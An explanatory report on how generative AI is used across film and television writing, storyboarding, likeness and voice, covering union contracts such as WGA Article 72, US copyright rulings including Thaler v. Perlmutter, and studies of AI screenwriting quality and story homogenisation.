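# How humans and AI divide the creative work of film and television: writing, storyboarding, likeness and voice

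## What are the stages of a production, and when is one human-led?

Textbooks divide film and television production into preproduction (everything before the camera runs), production (the shoot) and postproduction (editing, effects and sound), though these phases often overlap, according to Macmillan's *Production*, a textbook chapter. For most of the medium's history, people made the creative decisions in every phase and used machines to record, cut and project. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, video or sound after training on large collections of existing work. It can now do some version of many of the creative jobs, such as drafting a scene, drawing it, supplying a face for it and speaking the lines.

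Studios have adopted generative AI unevenly. Netflix had used it on roughly 300 titles by July 2026, mostly in postproduction, according to co-chief executive Ted Sarandos in eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026). Knowing who makes the decisions at each stage of a production helps explain why AI has spread faster in postproduction than in writing or acting.

### One scene, from idea to screen

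In an invented scene of about two minutes, two sisters, Ruth and Joan, ride the last ferry home in a storm, and Ruth admits that she has sold their mother's house.

In development, the scene is only part of a pitch. According to Hwb's *How a film is made*, a guide for Welsh schools, the idea may come from a director, a producer or a screenwriter, and the producer then raises the money. The people who fund the film have the most say at this point, because it can't be made without their money.

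The script comes next. The screenwriter decides what Ruth confesses and how long she takes to get there, and producers can ask for rewrites. On a feature film, the Directors Guild of America (DGA), the directors' union, has a contract that also requires the producer to consult the director on every script revision, though this right does not include a veto. In television, the person in charge of a series is usually a showrunner, a senior writer-producer, and directors change from episode to episode.

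A storyboard is a sequence of drawings or images that plans a scene shot by shot, such as whether the ferry scene opens on the black water or on Ruth's hands. In live action, the director and the cinematographer choose lenses, angles and camera movement together and write a shot list, and on some projects an artist draws the trickier sequences, according to Backstage's *Film Production*. Animation relies on storyboards much more heavily because the panels form the basis for the animation itself. There the artist works for a head of story, according to *Storyboard artist*, a job profile from ScreenSkills, the British screen industry's training body. Previsualisation produces a rough moving version of the scene before filming. Reel Canada's *Reel Opportunities* describes a previsualisation artist as working out how the effects will fit into the shots. For the ferry scene, that means working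 out how much deck to build and how much sea to add later.

Several people have to agree on who is cast. According to Berklee Online's *A Film Composer's Guide to the Movie Set*, a casting director may see hundreds of people for a role and put forward ten or twenty, the director chooses, and the financiers usually have to approve. The producer also shares in the choice, according to ScreenSkills' *Casting director* profile.

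On the day of the shoot, the actor takes over many of the decisions. Ruth can look at her sister or at the rail when she confesses. The director reacts and asks for another take. Under the DGA's rules, only the director may give notes to the cast and crew.

An editor assembles the takes. On most theatrical films, the director then has at least ten weeks to prepare a cut without interference before showing it to the producer and whoever holds final cutting authority, who may well not be the director. Meanwhile, effects artists add the storm behind the ferry. Wind has ruined one of Ruth's lines, so the actor records it again in a studio (called looping), and the producer must offer the director the chance to direct the session. Foreign-language dubbing generally comes later, with other actors and a dubbing director whom the distributor or a localisation company hires.

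Hardly any of these stages has a single decision-maker. One person proposes, another approves, and often a third carries out the work. The director of the ferry scene may never have drawn a panel or painted a wave. Film-making has always involved this kind of delegation, so not every use of software is a break with the past.

### What the tools take in and put out

A language model takes in text, such as a one-line instruction, an outline or a complete screenplay, and produces text in response. It writes its answer a small piece at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of all the text so far. It can turn a paragraph about two sisters on a ferry into a draft scene in seconds, or produce ten drafts.

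Image and video models turn a written description, often together with reference pictures, a sketch or existing footage, into a still image or a short clip. Most start from random visual noise and refine it in steps until it fits the description. *CinemaWorld* (2026), a study of AI effects for film viewers at home, lists products such as Veo and Runway, which make video from scripts, and LTX Studio and Katalist, which make storyboards. It also lists tools that alter existing footage, such as ILM FaceSwap, which replaces one face with another, and Flawless AI, which adjusts an actor's lips to match dubbed dialogue.

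Voice cloning uses recordings of a person speaking to turn a text, or another performer's reading of a line, into speech that sounds like that person. A production could use it to repair Ruth's ruined line without calling the actor back, or to have Ruth speak Spanish in the actor's voice.

The cloned voice would be a digital replica, a computer-made likeness or voice of an identifiable real person that a production uses to create or alter a performance. If the producers instead used a model to create Joan from scratch, she would be a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character that passes for a human actor but isn't recognisable as any real person.

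How much a person contributes varies greatly. Someone who types only "stormy sea at night" leaves nearly everything to the model, but they can decide far more themselves by supplying a camera path, a rough 3D scene and a dozen paintings of the right kind of wave.

### Human-led, AI-assisted and AI-generated work

A stage is human-led when a person makes the decisions that shape the result and is responsible for them, whatever tools are used. Work is AI-assisted when software improves or speeds up something that a person made or a camera recorded, and AI-generated when software produced the material. "Human-led" describes who decides, while the other two terms describe where the material came from, so a human-led stage can include AI-assisted or AI-generated work.

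The editing and effects stage of the ferry scene can include human-led, AI-assisted and AI-generated work. The editor watches eleven takes and picks the one in which Ruth hesitates, a human-led choice made without using AI. An AI tool then removes visual noise from the dark footage, which makes the shot AI-assisted. The sea beyond the rail is AI-generated because it comes from a video model.

The AI-generated sea is also human-led if an effects supervisor specified the swell, supplied drawings, rejected thirty versions and matched the final one to the cut. If somebody accepted the first result of a four-word prompt, it's hard to say that anyone led it.

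The industry hasn't agreed on where to draw this line. One proposal comes from a group of filmmakers, studio executives and technologists that the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, have convened privately since November 2023. Rushfield (2026), who sat in on the meetings, published the group's first public document in *First Look*. The group wanted to break up the term "AI" because it had come to cover everything from a familiar postproduction tool to a machine-made performance in place of an actor's. According to Magpie's summary, the document separates utility tools such as noise removal from "human generative workflows", in which artists direct the models, train them on their own art and revise the results in detail. A third category, "machine-generative", covers prompt-only material that substitutes for human work. The model case for human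 generative workflows is Connie He's animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, which used Google DeepMind's image generator but left the decisions on every frame to people.

The Mise En Scène Company, a film sales agency, has sponsored a stricter scheme, Human Provenance in Film's *AI Disclosure Taxonomy* (2026). The test in this draft standard for labelling films is whether AI enhanced human creative work or replaced human creative roles. A film with any AI-generated environment counts as "Generative AI" overall, however small the share, so rejecting thirty seas, as our supervisor did, would not change the label.

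The Kennedy group asks about control, which is closer to what "human-led" means than the sales agency's question about displaced work. But only the agency's test accounts for job losses, and a stage can stay human-led while losing most of the people who used to work in it. One supervisor with a good video model might do what a floor of effects artists did before. Anyone who hears a studio promise that humans will stay in charge should therefore ask how many people will remain.

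### The unions and the 2023 strikes

Much of the American evidence concerns union contracts. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers, and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors. Each bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the studios.

Their contracts set scale, the lowest pay allowed for a given job, and residuals, which are further payments to writers, actors and directors when a production is reused or keeps being shown. The actor playing Joan earns at least scale for her days on the ferry, and residuals if the film is later shown on television. Because both are paid to a person for doing a job, they can disappear if software does the job instead, unless the contract provides for them.

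AI was an issue in both 2023 strikes, which the writers began in May and the actors in July. Some picket signs read "AI is not art" and "Human writers only" (Widescreen Review, 2025). But the media lawyer Jampol (2025) notes in *Generative AI and the Future of Authorship* that the writers' deal did not ban AI. Some writers reportedly use it themselves. Under the actors' deal, studios must get consent and pay before making a digital replica (AI Magazine, 2026).

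### Five conditions

Sherwood News' *The US Copyright Office says AI-generated material can be copyrighted if* gave four reasons why studios had not used AI tools more freely: unclear copyright, the tools' performance, labour agreements and public outcry. Whether a stage stays human-led depends on these four conditions and a fifth, the money the tools save, without which no studio would use them.

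The tools' capabilities have changed fastest. A few years ago AI video gave people six-fingered hands. In May 2026 Runway, which sells the technology, called it "good enough to become invisible" when the story is strong. People who do the work have been less enthusiastic. *The limits of disruption*, by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, draws on interviews with twelve visual-effects practitioners and 26 news articles from the first half of 2025, and concludes that the debate often overstates how far AI has replaced creative labour. That evidence is already old for this field, and it concerns effects for established productions. Small producers can have a quite different view. A maker of short dramas who took part in *PrevizWhiz* (2026), a study of an AI previsualisation tool, preferred pure AI generation, then rough 3D scenes for AI to restyle, with live-action shooting as a last resort when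 the software couldn't manage, though he said the harder methods can produce better results.

The savings from AI depend on the stage of production. Morgan Stanley estimates that generative AI could cut production costs by almost a third, but the savings would vary by scene, because a storm at sea costs more to film than a conversation on a bench. The feature *Young Washington* used AI for its settings, which can be expensive to film. Its makers filmed real actors and surrounded them with AI-generated worlds, using a process that can add a backdrop within minutes of a take. Replacing the screenwriter would save less, because a screenplay costs little compared with a shoot.

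In the United States, the broad legal answer on ownership is fairly settled. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that using AI to assist human creativity does not affect copyright protection, that purely AI-generated material gets none, and that with current tools, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to count as an author. Works in between are judged case by case, so the Kennedy group's hope that artist-led generation can be copyrighted is plausible but unproven. Mills's *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a ruling against copyright for works with an AI as author.

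This matters less for the ferry's sea than for a character. The law firm Troutman (2025) quotes a Copyright Office example in which a film with AI-made effects is still copyrightable as a whole, even if the effects on their own are not. But studios license characters separately. No Film School's *The Supreme Court Just Ruled on AI Art* warns that if a model designed a monster without meaningful human involvement, a rival could use the monster in its own film. Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI-generated content.

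Some contracts require a person's consent, while others require only consultation, after which the producer may go ahead anyway. The DGA's 2026 contract requires only that an employer consult the director before using generative AI in a picture's creative elements. It also comes with a broader principle, which the DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) puts as "footage is footage": the director remains the director whether a camera or a computer made the images. This protects the director's lead over the ferry scene, but not the person who would have built the ferry.

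Audience demand is the hardest condition to judge. In an October 2023 Deloitte survey cited by the labelling scheme's sponsors, 70% of American consumers said they would rather watch a film written by a human than one written by generative AI. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Baringa, 31% said they would avoid creative content made wholly by AI. The sponsors sell films and hope to show that human authorship has commercial value, but they concede that these are stated preferences that viewers currently have no way to act on. *Young Washington* had taken more than $40 million by July 2026, double its production budget, but its cast was human, so its success is little evidence of whether people would pay to see a synthetic Ruth.

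A stage can stay human-led because of a single condition, since replacement requires all five to be met. Even if a model could play Ruth convincingly and cheaply, the studio could accept the copyright position, and viewers didn't mind, the contract would still prevent the studio from using a replica of a particular actor if she refused. The storyboard is much less protected. Viewers never see it, and the studio rarely needs to own it separately from the film, so two of the five conditions hardly apply. Even the strict labelling scheme requires no classification when AI helped only in development and none of its output reaches the screen.

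The conditions aren't absolute, either. A large enough saving may persuade a studio to accept a backdrop it can't own, and a large enough fee may persuade an actor to consent. The conditions also change at different speeds. If Ruth's performance stays with an actor only because the models aren't good enough, a better model could end that within months. A contract term lasts until the next round of bargaining, and only Congress or the courts could change the copyright rule.

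## How well can AI write a screenplay?

Language models can now attempt every part of a screenwriter's job: finding a premise, outlining, writing scenes and dialogue, finishing a draft and revising it in response to other people's notes. They can also attempt the script assessments that studios pay readers to do. The results are uneven. Models are good at producing options and structure, and they write competent scenes from a detailed outline. They have been weaker at dialogue with subtext and at small, exact revisions. Researchers ran nearly all the tests on models that stronger ones have since replaced, so the findings are better evidence of AI's abilities than of its limits.

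### From premise to full draft

The best models of 2022 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, less than a tenth of a typical feature screenplay. *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2022) describes Dramatron, a DeepMind system that got round this limit by building a script from the top down. The writer typed a log line, a sentence or two giving the central conflict. Dramatron used it to generate a title and characters, then scene summaries, then locations, and finally dialogue. The writer could edit or regenerate the output at any stage.

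Fifteen theatre and film professionals tried Dramatron, and all of them found it useful for inspiration. They also complained of characters who stated outright what they wanted, repetitive dialogue and scenes that contradicted each other. Some of the contradictions arose because Dramatron wrote each scene's dialogue without access to the dialogue from earlier scenes. Performers staged five of the scripts at a theatre festival in Edmonton, reading the first half aloud and improvising the rest. One reviewer called the result a hit and gave the improvisers part of the credit.

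Google DeepMind has since built Fabula, which generates a much fuller plan before it writes any lines. For each scene, the plan sets out what happens, what the audience learns and feels, what each character wants and what stands in the way. For the ferry scene, it might specify that Joan expects to move back into the house and that Ruth has to confess before they dock. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) interviewed or ran writing sessions with 42 experts, including screenwriters, playwrights and television executives. The experts praised Fabula most for structure. One writer thought it was terrific at breaking an idea into workable scenes, and another found it good at setting scenes but not great at dialogue.

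AI can easily generate premises. 魏 (2026) interviewed Zhang Chiyu, a screenwriter of the Chinese film *The Lychee Road*, for *AI 12分钟写完剧本，编剧要失业了？*. Zhang said that AI can turn a single idea into an outline, a set of relationships, a scene breakdown and several versions of the dialogue, which solves the problem of starting from nothing. Zhang thinks the writer still has to decide whether the story is worth telling and why it should be told now.

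Dialogue is harder, partly because characters in good screen dialogue often avoid the real subject. Ruth might talk about the state of the roof for a minute before Joan realises that Ruth has sold the house. In a weaker version, Ruth says that she sold it and feels guilty. Fabula's testers found some lines they liked, and one planned to steal some jokes for a drag queen character. Others called the writing generic or corny, and one said it had no grasp of irony. Attempts to get scripts in the style of Brecht or Pinter failed. At the time, Fabula ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose model from 2025. It had moved to newer models by February 2026, so some of these complaints may be out of date.

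魏 reports that one tool for short dramas turned a vague idea into a complete first draft in 12 minutes, for about 80 yuan (roughly $11). Those figures don't measure the draft's quality. Zhang worries about scripts that have a sound structure, the expected emotions and fluent lines but seem lifeless by the last page. Zhang thinks the writer's main skill is now judgement, such as noticing when a character does something only because the plot needs it.

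### Blind comparisons with professional writers

*Beyond Direct Generation* (Lei, Zong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, tested AI models on 32 scenes from the scripts of four television series. Each model received an outline, character profiles and a summary of earlier events, and wrote the scene. More than 20 professional television screenwriters then scored every version blind on a 12-point scale.

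The human scripts averaged 9.75, or excellent on that scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 6.95 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 6.69, both in the acceptable range. Alibaba's own system scored 8.06, or good. That system first writes the scene as plain prose, limited to what an audience could see and hear, and then converts the prose into a script. A version of the same model that wrote the script in one step scored 5.13. Lei and colleagues' explanation is that models are trained on many novels but comparatively few properly formatted screenplays.

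The paper also reports a 75% win rate for its system, but against other models, not people. Alibaba was testing its own product, and some of the judges may have recognised scenes from series they had watched. But the human scripts came from finished series, presumably after several rewrites, while the models were writing first drafts, so the gap between them probably looks larger than it is.

AI has done better in experiments with prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words, with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions, which included 20 sample passages and a detailed account of what should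 happen. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. The table gives the odds that readers chose the AI passage relative to the odds that they chose the human one. A figure above 1 means readers favoured the AI passage.

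| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Writing quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| MFA-trained | Closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General | Writing quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| General | Closeness to the author's style | 1.06 (no clear preference) | 16.65 |

General readers preferred the AI's writing even before fine-tuning. The experts preferred the human writing at first, then switched to the AI's after fine-tuning, though only modestly on quality, where they chose the AI passage about 58% of the time, compared with 70% for general readers. Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that the experts disliked, such as clichés. A detector that had caught 97% of the earlier AI passages caught only 3% of the new ones. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 of the writers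 after telling them what they had picked. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

These findings apply only partly to screenplays. Unlike a novel's readers, a film's audience hears the dialogue and sees what the cast and crew made of the rest of the script. The experts valued narrative voice and access to a character's inner life, and a script has little room for either. A 450-word passage also can't show whether a plot works over two hours.

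The imitation task may be closer to writing for television than to writing novels, though. A staff writer on an established series has to sound like the show, even if writers tend to find style imitation contrived because they want a voice of their own, as Mirowski and colleagues note. A studio could fine-tune a model on the show's old scripts if it had the right to use them for training. In the Alibaba test, extra training on scripts and novels narrowed but did not close the gap with professionals.

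### Rewriting to notes and reading for a studio

Much of a screenwriter's paid work is rewriting. A producer who asks for an angrier character wants different lines from her, a different reaction from another character and perhaps a changed scene much later, with everything else left alone. Fabula, an AI writing tool, was bad at this. One writer found that adding a character disrupted the rest of the plot, and another found that a character locked up in scene 3 was still free in scene 6. In response, the developers added controls that lock chosen parts of the story, and writers in follow-up sessions liked the flexibility.

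People and models may also differ more generally in how they revise. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, compared chains of people with chains of GPT-4 Turbo agents as they planned, wrote and revised very short stories. Paraphrasing made up 44% of what the AI agents did to story elements. People dropped or transformed elements much more often than the agents did, and this made up about 22% of their changes. Producers often ask for that kind of cut in their notes. Newer systems such as *Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (2025) divide revision among several AI agents, but that project scores its rewrites by prompting a language model, and a producer might disagree with the scores.

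Studio readers write coverage, a synopsis of a script with a verdict on whether to take it further. According to 魏, the Chinese producer Huace has a system that assesses a script of 200,000 to 500,000 characters in five minutes, a job that used to take three days. That speed is useful to a company with a large backlog, but it isn't evidence that the verdicts are good.

Fabula's developers built an automatic rater that scores a script against 63 guidelines, such as giving the characters clear goals. When it compared pairs of screenplays, its preferences had a correlation of 0.83 with those of human judges. However, Fabula had generated all of those screenplays, and choosing between two AI scripts is easier to automate than finding one remarkable script among many human ones. The developers also acknowledge that a rater designed to reduce inconsistency might filter out the oddities that experienced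 writers value.

Human judges often disagree about screenplays, so software has no consistent human verdict to match. In *R²* (2025), a study of turning novels into screenplays, the best agreement between two evaluators was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and some pairs agreed less than they would have by chance.

### What screenwriters use it for

Most writers in these studies want some help from AI, but few want it to write for them. For *Holding the Line*, Behrooz, Tian and colleagues (2024) interviewed 37 writers, including screenwriters, and found that most were interested in AI assistance to some degree, though some needed firm boundaries to feel comfortable. An expert scriptwriter who tested a dialogue tool for *Script2Screen* (2025) said that most developers seem surprised to learn that writers don't want a program to write for them.

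The writers who tried Fabula mostly thought it would be useful early on, to get past a bad first draft, fill in a story's world or try out ideas. One would use it only at the beginning and not in production. Screenwriters also wanted to upload an existing script and see how changing a character would affect later episodes. Tang Weihang, another screenwriter 魏 interviewed, still writes by hand but uses AI for research.

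The time savings are less certain than the 12-minute draft suggests. One playwright said that reviewing Fabula's many amateurish versions took longer than writing a scene from scratch. Several writers who teach worried that students would never learn to plot if software did it for them. The participants had all agreed to try an AI tool, and many were recruited through the researchers' own networks, so the sample probably excludes writers who refuse to use AI.

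Commercial tools are also finding users. In December 2026, the screenwriting program Screenburn had more than 600 writers and five microdrama studios in its trial. Myers (2026), in *AI-AI-GO!*, was unimpressed, noting that the WGA has 21,000 members and that microdramas are formulaic, with a cliffhanger every two minutes. He is right that 600 is a small number, but buyers of formulaic work may want only a competent, unsurprising script.

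### Why AI stories come out alike

Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that plot ideas from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to each other. If a hundred writers asked the same model for ideas about two sisters and a house, each might write a better story than they would have alone, but a producer who read all hundred might find them repetitive.

Li and colleagues found that readers rated the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35. But the AI stories were less diverse. The team converted each story into numbers that represent its meaning and calculated how much it differed from other stories on the same prompt, with 0 meaning no difference. The human stories scored 0.53 and the AI stories 0.19. For example, two separate AI chains both produced a researcher for whom a conscious AI makes up for a lost daughter.

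The human contributors were online workers earning $3.25 for a 20-minute task, so the creativity scores are weak evidence about professionals. Some of the variety in the human writing also came from people going off topic. One draft, about a young man asleep on a bench, ignored much of its prompt and scored 3.75 for creativity. The next person turned the man into an AI waking up to its first experience, and the score rose to 5.75.

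Larger comparisons found similar results. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. *StoryScope* (2026) compared more than 60,000 stories by people and five language models, and could identify the AI fiction from narrative choices alone, so rewording an AI story won't hide where its plot came from. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), variety fell further as more people used AI.

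Critics of this research say the experiments give people too little time to work with the AI. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that people moved away from the AI's first suggestions as they went on, and recovered much of the lost variety, but not all of it. Critics also say the sameness comes from everyone using the same model in the same way. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten AI personas, and confirmed that the plots were diverse. Both objections are reasonable, but both depend on effort, and a writer with a deadline may well take the first decent suggestion.

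The stage at which a person contributes also matters. When Li and colleagues put one human role into an otherwise all-AI chain, human planning and human revision both increased variety, but revision lowered the creativity ratings while planning kept them at the AI level. Fabula's testers, however, said they wanted AI mainly for early ideas, the stage where a human contribution helped most in that study.

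### Does a script need lived experience?

Many screenwriters argue that AI can't write truthfully about life because it has no life of its own. For example, a comedian from Kazakhstan who tested Fabula wanted a sassy older Central Asian woman, like women she knew, but kept getting a bland one. When she asked for a Muslim character, the software supplied a generic Muslim name and changed nothing else.

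The blind tests count against the strongest version of this argument, because MFA-trained readers preferred passages from a fine-tuned model with no lived experience. Human writers also routinely invent what they haven't experienced, as in films about ancient Rome.

In both blind tests, though, people had already decided what the story was about. The prose prompts described what happened in a passage by the original author, and the Alibaba prompts outlined a scene. When AI agents planned their own plots in the short-story experiment, they kept arriving at similar ones. So lived experience doesn't seem necessary for writing a convincing page, but it may still be a good source of things to write about. If Ruth's confession comes from something the screenwriter's own sister once said, no other writer using the same model is likely to come up with the same one.

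### Are length and coherence the real limit?

A different argument is that AI can write a good page but can't keep a whole screenplay coherent. As recently as October 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that a language model could not by itself balance coherence, theme and plot across thousands of words, but that models would eventually be able to.

By then, the memory limit was already gone. Mirowski and colleagues put the capacity of Gemini 2.5 at 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 1.5 million words. That is enough for some sixty feature screenplays, and a thousand times Dramatron's capacity. A model of late 2026 can take in every episode of a series before writing the next one.

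A model can have the whole script in memory and still write an ending that doesn't follow from the beginning, as happened with the character who was free in scene 6. But that was a lightweight model from 2025, and by August 2026 魏 was describing AI as a way to check long scripts for plot holes and tangled relationships. Length hasn't kept AI out of novels, which are much longer than screenplays. *StoryScope* reports that a detector flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and people may have steered and edited those books heavily, but length no longer seems to protect screenwriters.

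Fabula's most experienced testers wanted surprise more than coherence. An executive producer wanted the story to go somewhere unexpected, and two playwrights asked for more non sequiturs or an "absurdity dial". A model with a longer memory could keep every detail of a story consistent and still write a predictable plot.

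## Who is the writer when AI has been used?

On a production under the WGA's contract, the writer is always a person. The contract determines who gets credited and paid for the script. American copyright law, which determines whether the studio can stop others from using the script, also requires a human author. A script can meet the contract's requirements and still not qualify for copyright.

### The union's rules

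The 2023 writers' strike ended with a new article on generative AI, Article 72, in the union's main agreement with the studios. The full text is in the WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023), the memorandum of agreement. Under the article, AI is not a person and therefore can't be a "writer", so anything it writes "shall not be considered literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts that union rules cover. AI output doesn't count as source material either, which means existing work, such as a novel, that a script adapts.

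A company that gives a writer AI-generated material as the basis for a script has to disclose where the material came from. The company can't require writers to use ChatGPT or a similar program, though it can require software that produces no writing, such as a plagiarism checker. Writers may choose to use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies. One writer quoted in LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms in WGA Deal Set Guardrails for the Industry* described this permission as "us being open to the future", but said every writer he knew loathed the technology.

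The new contract between the WGA and the studios, agreed in April 2026, keeps all these rules until 1 May 2030 (WGA, 2026). Its only addition on AI is about notifying the union when a company licenses scripts for training.

The disclosure rule may be narrower than writers assume. The guild's guide for members, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, says companies must disclose AI-generated notes. But Article 72 refers to written material that the company tells the writer to use as the basis for a script, so a studio could argue that the rule doesn't cover notes on an existing draft.

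For the union's purposes, whether AI-written passages count as literary material depends on who used the software. If a writer uses AI with the company's consent, the result counts, including any passages the model wrote, but the same passages don't count if the company generates them and hands them over. The amount of AI text in the script doesn't matter.

### Following the fee, the credit and the residuals

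Suppose a studio uses a model to generate a complete screenplay about Ruth, Joan and their mother's house, then hires a screenwriter, Nora, to rewrite it. The film will cost at least $5 million, which makes it "high budget" under the contract.

Without a special rule, a studio could generate a bad script with AI for almost nothing, hire a professional to make it usable, and call that work a rewrite. Revision pays much less than original writing, as *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) notes.

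Article 72 includes almost exactly this case as an example. The AI draft doesn't change Nora's minimum fee, so the studio has to pay her the minimum for a full screenplay, plus a supplement for writers who receive no assigned material to work from. In the 2026–27 rates published by the AMPTP (2026), those are $103,822 and $23,077, a total of $126,899. The WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) gives the same total for an original screenplay without a treatment (a prose version of the story).

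Now suppose that a human writer, Leo, wrote the first draft. Nora's minimum for an ordinary rewrite is $46,152. If the studio wants her to replace all or substantially all of Leo's script, the 2026 contract has a new minimum of $57,500 for a "page-one rewrite", but it applies only if her own contract uses that term.

The page-one rate covers revisions to an assigned screenplay. Under Article 72, AI material doesn't count as assigned when the studio works out Nora's pay, so the rate doesn't apply to her rewrite of the AI draft, however thorough it is. If the AI material did count as assigned, her minimum would fall by $69,399.

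The studio also pays 27.75% of the fee into the writers' pension, health and parental-leave funds, which widens the gap.

| | AI draft | Leo's draft, page-one rewrite | Leo's draft, ordinary rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's minimum fee | $126,899 | $57,500 | $46,152 |
| Studio's cost with contributions | about $162,100 | about $73,500 | about $59,000 |
| Earlier work that counts towards credit | None | Leo's | Leo's |
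| Who could receive residuals | Nora | Leo, Nora or both | Leo, Nora or both |

Credit works the same way. According to the guild's advice page for members, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a writer in Nora's position counts as the first writer of the screenplay. If nobody else works on the script, she doesn't share the credit. If the studio later hires Leo to rewrite her version, he gets the rewrite minimum, and her script counts when the guild's rules determine the credits. If Leo wrote first, his draft is the one that counts, and Nora could share the credit or get none.

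Residuals go to the credited writers, and no share goes to the AI model or the studio that ran it. Losing a credit can therefore cost a writer more than a low fee. According to the WGA's summary of the 2026 deal, three years of residuals on a one-hour episode made for Netflix come to $89,370, or $44,685 each for two writers who split them equally.

Nora also stays eligible for separated rights under the contract, which the writer of original material can keep even though the studio owns the script. These rights include payments for sequels.

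Nora may also be entitled to a paid rewrite. According to the WGA's *The Writers' Deal Hub*, a company that hires someone to write a first draft for up to 225% of the minimum must also pay for a rewrite. That limit is $285,523 for an original screenplay without a treatment. The rule ought to cover Nora if she is the first writer, but the example in Article 72 doesn't mention it.

These figures are minimums. A writer who usually earns far more negotiates her own fee, and the studio can argue that an AI draft makes the job quicker and should therefore lower the fee.

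Studios might also be able to get around the rule, because Article 72 covers only AI material that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. A studio might publish an AI-generated novel and then hire Nora to adapt it. The companies have promised not to evade the rule by publishing AI material, but the union might struggle to prove that evasion was the purpose.

### Why the studio needs a human author

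A studio usually owns a script because it hired the writer. American law treats the employer as the author of a work made for hire, so a company can be the author of a script, though a person still has to write it.

In the leading case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", and listed its author as the Creativity Machine, a system he had built. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025, as Bomboy recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The court held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

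Lawyers differ on how much the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case settled. A refusal sets no precedent, and Morgan Lewis points out that the Court could still take up the question. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore overstates the effect when it describes the refusal as essentially applying the rule nationwide. The difference is small in practice for now, because the Copyright Office already applies the rule to registrations across the country.

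*Thaler* was also an easy case because Thaler named the machine as the author and so gave up the argument that he was the author himself. The court never had to decide how much a person must contribute to count as the author, which a studio with a partly AI-written script would need to know.

The Copyright Office's January 2025 report used an AI-generated picture of a cat in a robe to show why prompts alone don't make the user an author. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025), the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, or mention the human hand that appeared in the picture. The Office also rejected the argument that repeated prompting makes the user an author.

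By this reasoning, if a producer asks for a film about two sisters and a house and the model writes 110 pages, the producer has supplied only an idea, which copyright doesn't protect. Asking for another thirty drafts and choosing the best one wouldn't make the producer its author.

A person can still own part of the result. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the example of human work that remains perceptible in the AI output. If Nora writes Ruth's confession and has a model tidy it up, the parts that are recognisably hers stay protected. The Office also recognises creative arrangement, so if she builds an original structure out of a dozen AI-written scenes, she may have a copyright in the structure but not in the scenes.

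A pending case could change the Office's position on prompts. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won an award at a state fair, and he is suing over the Office's refusal to register it. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Allen compares using AI to using a camera. The Office replied in January 2026 that he was claiming expression that Midjourney had created. The Colorado court had not ruled by June 2026. Allen's argument is more useful to studios than Thaler's because he says a person was the author and the software was the tool.

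The studio's rights depend largely on what Nora does with the AI draft. If she replaces all of it, the studio owns a fully human script. If she keeps forty pages word for word, the copyright covers her own writing and perhaps her arrangement of the whole, but not the text of those pages. If one of them contains Ruth's confession, the studio could still stop people from copying the film, but it would have a weak case against a playwright who used the speech on stage.

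This is why a studio can own a script outright only if the script has a human author. It is also why the companies wanted Article 72 to protect them too, and they kept the right to reject any use of AI that could harm a script's copyright. Knobbe Martens advises people who want copyright in AI-related work to document their own contribution thoroughly. For a screenplay, that might mean keeping dated drafts and a record of which passages came from a model.

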